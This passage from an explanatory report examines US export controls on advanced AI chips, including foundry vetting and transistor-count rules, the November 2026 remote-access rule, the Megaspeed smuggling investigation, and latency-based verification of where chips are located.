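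The foundry sends those reports every quarter. They include the designer's name, address and contact person, and the product names and quantities of the chips the designer bought that fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a. The foundry must also complete a vetting form on whether the designer is a legitimate company, whether it or anyone else in the deal appears on a US restricted-party list, whether a freight company is named as the final destination and whether anyone is paying a suspiciously high price. If any answer raises a concern, the foundry has to resolve it before going ahead.

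The vetting form is useful, but a front company with a real office, a clean name and ordinary prices could pass most of its questions. Approved designers receive closer government scrutiny at the start, and foundries must keep checking them afterwards.

### Evidence from the transistor count

A foundry that can't rely on the designer may be able to rely on the transistor count of the finished package instead. The foundry can state the count itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise, an approved packaging company must state it. BIS initially approved 24 such companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

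The transistor count must be below 30 billion. The January 2025 rule raises this limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Nobody counts the transistors one by one. The estimate for each die is:

transistors = density of the manufacturing process × area of the die

A process that fits 125 million transistors into a square millimetre would give a 320 mm² die a count of 40 billion. The die would have to be smaller than 240 mm² to stay below 30 billion. If a package contains several advanced logic dies, the company adds their counts together, so splitting a large chip into two dies of 20 billion transistors each doesn't get around the limit.

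### A 40-billion-transistor chip

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could work through an order like this:

1. Check whether the product is a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors. If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. Check whether the designer is approved. If so, accept its statement about whether the chip is in category 3A090.a.
3. If the designer isn't approved, check whether it is authorised. If so, accept its statement, vet the company and report its orders.
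4. If it is neither, find out who will package the chip. The foundry can do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or send the chip to an approved packaging company.
5. Get that packager's statement of the transistor count. A count below 30 billion overcomes the presumption.
6. If none of this works, treat the chip as a restricted AI chip and get any licence that its destination requires.

Suppose a start-up in Munich orders a chip from TSMC to compress video for streaming services. The chip has 40 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, and its processing performance is 800, far below the main AI threshold.

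The chip is advanced enough for the presumption to apply, and the start-up isn't on the approved list. But Germany is on the partner lists and the founders own the company, so the start-up is authorised if it agrees to the reporting conditions. TSMC can then accept the start-up's statement that this isn't an AI chip, regardless of the transistor count.

If the same company had its headquarters in Tel Aviv, TSMC would have to go on to check the transistor count, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. The chip's 40 billion transistors are too many, so TSMC would have to treat it as an AI chip, although it is a video chip with only a sixth of the performance set by the main threshold. The start-up could apply for approval, shrink the design or ask TSMC to seek a licence where one was needed.

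A transistor count is easy to check, but it measures how large a chip is and is a poor guide to what the chip can do. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop processor, has 37 billion transistors and would fail a test based on this count if Apple weren't an approved designer.

### The industry's objections

In its March 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepts that export controls are necessary and mostly objects that the presumption catches harmless chips.

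The association wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be useful for training AI. That would leave a gap, because five such dies in one package could hold almost 50 billion transistors. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or similar capability, such as direct connections between dies. That version seems reasonable.

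It also objected to the paperwork for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch usually contains only a few hundred dies of each design. If BIS wouldn't exempt these wafers outright, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per batch for each end user. Six hundred dies would be a tiny fraction of the millions that Heim attributed to the Sophgo design. But a smuggler would still need prototypes, so an exemption would remove an early chance for the foundry to question the order. The foundry could still question it when the customer ordered in volume.

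Another request would exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and sends out only for packaging. The foundry is its own customer for these chips, so there is no hidden designer.

The most serious practical complaint was about timing. When a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs a statement from the packaging company before it can ship the wafers there. The finished package doesn't exist yet, so the packaging company has to base its statement on the planned design. The association proposed dropping the requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies. BIS could instead keep the check by accepting a provisional statement and requiring a final count after packaging.

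The association also asked BIS for clearer wording on two points. It wanted BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. Foundries add these transistors, which do no computing, to keep the surface of a wafer even during production. The association also asked whether approval of a packaging company covers its subsidiaries, for example whether ASE's approval extends to SPIL, which ASE owns.

The association also warned, more broadly, that US controls push foreign customers towards suppliers outside American control. That is less convincing for this rule than for many others, because designers that need the newest processes have very few foundries to choose from, and the main ones all depend on American equipment. However, there are more options for an older 16-nanometre product, including SMIC.

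### More time to apply

From 13 April 2026, a designer in Taiwan or a partner country would have had to apply for approval to keep its authorised status, which would then have lasted only 180 days from the application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the deadline to 31 December 2026 in a short final rule, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which took effect on 7 April, six days before the original deadline. The extension was meant to give companies longer to apply and BIS longer to process the applications. BIS expected it to lead to 20 more approved designers.

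The Munich start-up therefore still counts as authorised in early December 2026, even though it has not applied. If it applies on 31 December, its status lasts until 29 June 2027. After that it needs approval, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt its production even if nobody has doubts about the company.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

The November rule makes a chip designer's location and ownership matter more to foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says this gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The rule also covers remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres and sales to several more countries.

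According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule no longer accepts a transistor count from either a foundry or an approved packaging company for some designers. This applies to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which cover countries that raise national-security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo. It also applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A foundry working for any of these designers generally needs the designer to be approved or authorised.

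The rule also requires a licence to ship an advanced chip in category 3A090.a anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This appears to fix a weakness in the January 2025 rule, which relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it. Without the worldwide requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was restricted and still not need a licence to ship it to some destinations.

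The results for five fictional designers, none of whose chips is really an AI chip, would probably be:

| Designer | Transistors | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US company | 40 billion | Its own statement is enough | Same |
| Authorised German start-up | 40 billion | Its own statement is enough, with reports to BIS | Same, but it must apply by 31 December |
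| Israeli start-up, not approved | 40 billion | Presumed an AI chip; licence depends on destination | Licence for any destination |
| Singaporean start-up, not approved | 25 billion | Packager's count is enough | Count no longer enough; approval or a licence |
| Chinese company | 25 billion | Packager's count is enough | Count no longer enough; cannot be approved, so a licence |

The last row could affect the most products. If the summary in National Law Review is right, a Chinese designer of a phone processor with 25 billion transistors must now apply for a licence to show that the processor isn't a data-centre chip. Sophgo would have had to do the same, whatever it told TSMC about its product.

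Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for unapproved Israeli designers of advanced AI chips with transistor counts over the limit. These designers have to wait for approval or a licence before selling, while a German competitor can keep selling as BIS considers its application. Nvidia's engineers in Israel should be less affected because they work for an approved company.

The rule gave companies little time to adjust, since it took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The allowance won't help much with wafers still in production, because an advanced wafer usually takes about three months to make. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

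According to Holland & Knight, BIS says an existing ban on supplying AI hardware "for" Chinese companies has always covered indirect purchases by those companies. On that reading, the ban would cover chips an intermediary ordered for Huawei, even if they were delivered outside China.

### The purchasing question in reverse

Under the federal chip ban, contractors have to find out from their suppliers who made a chip, because the buyer wants to know. The foundry rule instead requires the maker to establish who designed the chip, and sometimes who owns the designer, before shipping it.

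A foundry that knows nothing about its customer has to assume that the chip is restricted, whereas the laptop reseller in the earlier example could certify in good faith without knowing who made every chip. Designers therefore have a strong reason to answer the foundry's questions, while a memory supplier may lose little by giving a laptop company a vague answer.

The foundry rule is also easier to enforce because it covers fewer companies. The FAR Council expects about 275,000 contractors and suppliers to make inquiries under the purchasing ban, but only a few foundries can make chips in category 3A090.a. BIS can inspect those foundries and compare their quarterly reports. A foundry also has direct evidence about the product because it made the wafer and knows the size of each die.

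TSMC can measure a die exactly, but it has no comparable evidence about who owns the customer. If a Chinese company secretly paid the founders of a design firm in Taiwan to order chips on its behalf, the firm's registration, address and listed shareholders could all look normal. Until 31 December 2026, the firm could also become authorised without applying to the government. TSMC could then make the chips without knowing who they were really for.

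## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

The designer of an Nvidia GPU is already known, so foundry checks add little. Officials worry more about where the chip goes after Nvidia sells it. For most of the time since the controls on China began in October 2022, BIS's policy was to refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips. Chinese companies can still get access to them indirectly. A buyer in a third country may purchase the chips lawfully and pass them on to Chinese companies, which is called diversion. The buyer may also keep the chips in its own data centre and rent out their computing power to Chinese companies over the internet, without any chip entering China.

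The export documents can be accurate in both cases, because they describe the first buyer. A seller who checked everything on the day of the sale may nonetheless be supplying a Chinese AI company a year later.

In his opening statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Senator Tim Scott, named smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the US rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But at the hearing he told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

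### How many chips

Customs records don't capture smuggled chips, so any total is an inference. A June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because such an estimate has to combine known cases with assumptions about undiscovered smuggling.

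In 2025 the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months, according to Transformer. Assuming each chip cost between $30,000 and $60,000, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips. A year at the same pace would bring the total to between 67,000 and 133,000, which is within the CNAS range but below its median. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because they cover different years and the newspaper could count only the deals it found.

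Criminal cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, though a charge is not a conviction. In May 2026 the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It therefore seems safe to say that smugglers move tens of thousands of chips a year, and possibly hundreds of thousands, but the evidence does not support a narrower estimate.

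### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia systems and rents out their computing power, a business known as a neocloud. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025, which traced Megaspeed to a Singapore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. In 2024 Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), committed the company to buying $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs over a year. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

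Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and says it follows export rules. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries and was its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia's statement about shareholders and the Financial Times report could both be true, since Alibaba could lend to Megaspeed and be its customer without owning shares in it.

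The US government confirmed its investigation on 16 November 2026, after reports about a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had led him to resign. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days. According to dpa-AFX, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

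The joint statement does not say whether prosecutors have charged anyone. US intelligence memos allege that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, but the Justice Department has not concluded that she acted as an agent, according to Jornal do Comércio's *EUA investigam Megaspeed desde 2024 por suspeitas ligadas a chips da Nvidia* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls the claim groundless, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

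The most important allegation for tracing concerns the months after June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the report is right, listing one company did not stop sales to another in the same group. If Nvidia is also right, officials knew about the shipments.

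Huang told the senators that he learned of the government's investigation "sometime in 2024" but couldn't recall when he heard about the "no sell" list, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them. Lawmakers who privately questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

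A seller's belief about where its chips will go is not a complete defence, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask.

Later reports put the deals Alice Huang helped arrange at $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the prices assumed earlier, that would buy 200,000 to 400,000 chips, enough to change the national estimate. Nobody has shown publicly how many of them, if any, went to China.

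### Conditions for selling H200s to China

While the Megaspeed investigation continued, the Trump administration created a legal way to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, under conditions that require the exporter to prove facts about chips it will soon no longer control.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests. Blackwell data-centre GPUs fail on bandwidth. To get the easier review, an exporter has to certify that:

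- an independent laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before export;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need;
- the recipient will check its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

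The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample instead of every chip, but unlike L-3's testers, it chooses the sample itself. The test confirms that the chip is no faster than the licence allows, but can't show what happens to the chip after it arrives in Shanghai.

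Under the volume cap, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau together. The exporter supplies the number of American shipments, and BIS can compare it with Nvidia's sales records.

Customer checks are the weakest condition because the Chinese recipient carries them out. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of an exporter's certification, but US officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

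The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports from Taiwan or Malaysia, so a Taiwanese-made H200 has to enter the United States for testing, and the January tariff is due on entry.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. Few may arrive now, because Nvidia said on its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

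### Subsidiaries and affiliates

A rule that applies only to shipments to China does not cover chips sent to a Chinese company's office in Kuala Lumpur. In November 2023 BIS therefore began to require licences for advanced chips going to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (a group that includes China), wherever the company operated.

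The AI Diffusion Rule absorbed this requirement in January 2025. When BIS decided that May not to enforce the new rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring, but the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

The test works only if the exporter can find the ultimate parent. It might not have caught Megaspeed, if Nvidia was right that the company had no Chinese shareholders.

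A second ownership rule concerns companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei. Traditionally, a listed company's subsidiary was free of the restrictions unless BIS listed it too. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed companies' stakes are added together. If two listed companies owned 30% and 20% of a server dealer in Thailand, the dealer would be restricted. If the smaller stake were 19%, it would not be, even if the two owners appointed every director, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. A loan like Alibaba's would not count either.

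The Affiliates Rule was in force for less than six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications in a year (Federal Register, 2025). The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The new date matches the US–China trade truce, under which Beijing has suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

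The security rule has become something to bargain with, like Commerce's shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment. Exporters don't know whether they will have to identify their customers' shareholders next month. The firm advises them to prepare anyway, since BIS could bring the rule back without further notice.

### The November rule on data centres

Unlike these earlier measures, the interim final rule of 19 November 2026 deals fully with foreign-owned data centres that keep their chips and rent them to Chinese customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency's own regulation.

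An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. As in the January tariff, the score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. This keeps the score fair, because a chip typically does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 is as fast as the H200 but has less memory, so it gets the same score:

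1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. Each Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks scores about 40,000, so 300 of them, or a little more than four 72-GPU racks, reach the limit. This is low compared with the clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs that companies use to train the largest models.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share computing work over a network as a unified whole. For a Chinese customer that rents H100s, the rule would probably work like this:

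| Chips rented | Arrangement | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | One data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 | One data centre | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 + 400 | Two linked data centres | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 + 400 | Two unconnected data centres | 6.3 million each | Apparently not |

The score measures speed, not hours of use. A company that rents 800 chips for a day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite getting more than 300 times as much computing. It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together the computing power it provides to unrelated Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the method for adding up computing power as key issues for public comment.

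#### What the data centre has to know

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan bought its GPUs for local customers and later rents 800 of them to a company from Beijing, it needs BIS's permission, even if it had no part in the original export. Sellers must tell buyers about this duty. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects an exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, that is a red flag the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

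As under the foundry rule, a customer that doesn't provide information can be denied chips. The evidence is harder to check, though, because a chip seller in California has to rely on a Malaysian company's account of its Chinese customers.

Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, is excluded, but a data centre must file with BIS to claim the exclusion. A GPU can switch from recommending videos to training a language model on the same day, so it would be hard to verify from outside that it is used only for recommendations.

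Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also includes claims about whether earlier remote-access deals were lawful, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Companies that believed they were following the law in 2025 may dispute BIS's claims in court.

#### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson. BIS will decide case by case, considering how well each country controls exports and works with US investigators.

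American-headquartered buyers in those countries don't need the licence, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further users, the exact product, the quantity and the date. BIS would then have a register of who received which chips, which an inspector could check against the chips on site.

A diverter can get around the five-country list by moving to a sixth country. The rule lets BIS add countries, but BIS first has to notice the move.

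### How signal delay can locate a chip

A register shows where chips ought to be. To learn where they are, officials can visit, or they can ask the chips.

The method most often proposed depends on the private key inside a modern GPU. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, runs the usual signature check on the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

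d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time, v is the fastest speed the signal could have travelled at, and d is the distance to the chip. The formula divides by two because the signal goes out and comes back.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 3 / 2 = 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio links can be faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 450 kilometres, which still rules out China.

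If a chip's reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow connection. Congestion can make a chip seem further away but never nearer, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is.

The method works best far from the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there after 2 milliseconds could still be in China. Adding landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one warehouse in Johor from another.

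A successful check shows where the chip's private key is at that moment. If someone had extracted the key, as researchers did from an Intel processor in 2025, a computer in Johor could respond in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. A chip with no network connection can't respond at all, and a missing response may mean theft, a power cut or a broken part. Regular checks help because investigators would have a lead if a thousand GPUs stopped responding in the same week.

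A chip's location also does not identify its user. A GPU in Johor that trains a model for a company in Hangzhou passes every distance test, so a location check cannot replace the November rule's customer records.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Its doubts about feasibility were already questionable in September 2025, when Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s. The group had a fairer point that tracking was untested, because a demonstration with willing participants is much easier than checking millions of chips when some of their owners want to cheat.

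Nvidia also had a commercial reason for concern. China's internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned the company over the H20. A timed, signed reply gives nobody the power to switch a chip off, but customers may still prefer a chip without any tracking.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, collects data without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according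 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Customers can use the tool's results to show BIS which chips they have and where. The tool covers three generations of GPU, but its cryptographic identity check works only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest, Hopper, so the evidence is weaker for two of the chips central to the smuggling reports.

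Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions it has sold. It has not given a start date for the requirement. It also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Most neoclouds need Nvidia's next generation of chips, so the threat of losing their supply could be enough to make them comply if Nvidia were willing to cut them off.

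The customers with the most to hide are the least likely to run the software honestly. Huang conceded in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn the voluntary effort into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law passed, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. That wording favours existing methods, such as signal delay, over new hardware. Exporters would also have to report to BIS any diversion or tampering they learned of, and the Commerce and Defense departments would study further safeguards,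 according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, who cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. As of early December the act is not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

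The version in the defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", as Eastland describes it. Allowing inventory monitoring could weaken the act considerably if a customer's own count were enough, since the replica servers in the Super Micro case show that such a count might be of little use. Monitoring that required a signed reply from every GPU would be nearly as strong as a location check. The Commerce Department would probably have to decide which definition applies.

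A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on remote access into law, so BIS could not drop them as easily as it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

BIS is a small agency that enforces export controls worldwide. In 2025, Transformer described BIS's resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. The CNAS report that year counted one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries in the November rule are in that region, though BIS may have added officers since.

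BIS's estimates imply that the H200 policy and the Affiliates Rule would together add about 345 licence applications a year if both are in effect. That excludes the five-country licences and the existing data centres that must apply by February. BIS estimated the extra paperwork for the 100 H200 applications at 28.3 hours, or 17 minutes each. That seems far too low for an application that must cover laboratory tests, American supply, foundry capacity and a list of remote users. Reviewing the applications will also add to the work of BIS staff.

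In its joint statement on Megaspeed, the government points to the 17 defendants and an eighteen-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration as results. A few very large fines could account for much of that increase, so it is a poor measure of how many cases BIS can handle. The Megaspeed case began in 2024, and no charges are publicly known yet. Criminal investigations often take that long, but a GPU loses much of its value in the meantime.

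BIS will probably be able to enforce the parts of the rules that depend on a few large companies. It can audit Nvidia's H200 shipments and compare monthly reports from a handful of server makers. But it can't visit every data centre in Asia to ask who rents the machines, so it has to rely on exporters to ask, and on the threat of penalties to make them do so properly.

Whistleblowers could help track chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. It would also require BIS to open a formal investigation of each credible report within 60 days, which is a good rule only if BIS has enough investigators. The bill still needed House approval after the Senate vote.

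More staff would not fix enforcement if the Commerce Department is unwilling to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee expects Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

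## Trusted-partner rules and the traceable hardware they assume

Some buyers face fewer checks because the US government trusts them or the country they operate in. This lets BIS, a small agency, concentrate on everyone else. But an approved buyer's chips can still end up elsewhere, and most of these arrangements rely on close checks of the buyer and an assumption that the hardware stays with that buyer.

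### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for destinations Washington trusted. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

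Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of country. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could not buy any. Most other countries could buy up to a cap, usually a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government could raise its cap through an agreement with Washington.

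A company could also exceed the cap if BIS approved it as a validated end user. Since 2007, BIS has granted this status to particular sites abroad, which can then receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. It added a version for data centres in 2024, which the Diffusion Rule expanded. Companies from top-tier countries that were approved to build above the caps had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s would have had to keep at least 300,000 in the top tier and could have put at most 28,000 in a middle-tier country such as Malaysia.

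BIS could have enforced a national cap by adding up deliveries, and a chip later smuggled from Malaysia to China would still have counted toward Malaysia's cap. The 75% limit required more tracing because a company had to know where all its chips were at any time. The rule also set standards for data centres that stored the weights of the most powerful models, including "supply chain independence", which would have led operators to ask where their equipment came from. But the rule relied on company reports and inspections, not on evidence from the chips.

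#### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule nonetheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether Commerce should have sent Congress its announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Commerce argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in its decision of 12 May 2026, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*. It found that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it takes effect. It also noted that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force until Commerce finished rescinding it.

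Exporters could be fairly confident that nobody would prosecute them, but a later administration might in principle have treated their shipments as violations. The November 2026 rule ended this uncertainty by rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced. The rescission removed the tiers, the control on model weights and the data-centre version of validated end-user status.

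The general validated end-user programme remains in place, but companies that rely on the status may lose it. Samsung and SK hynix used it to bring American equipment into their Chinese memory plants. BIS withdrew their approval from the end of 2025 and then reportedly gave them annual licences instead.

### Buyers with an American parent

The November rule's licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, does not apply to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. An American headquarters is easy to verify and puts the company's managers within reach of US courts, but it is weaker evidence of what happens in a warehouse in Johor. The men accused in the Super Micro smuggling case also had links to an American company.

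The exemption depends on the monthly reports to BIS, but National Law Review's list of their contents does not include serial numbers. BIS would learn that a site received 2,000 GPUs of a particular model, but could not identify the individual units from the reports.

Law firms differ on who must report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the exporter files, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American-owned recipients must report. The exporter and the recipients might each assume the other is reporting, and the exemption is lost if neither does.

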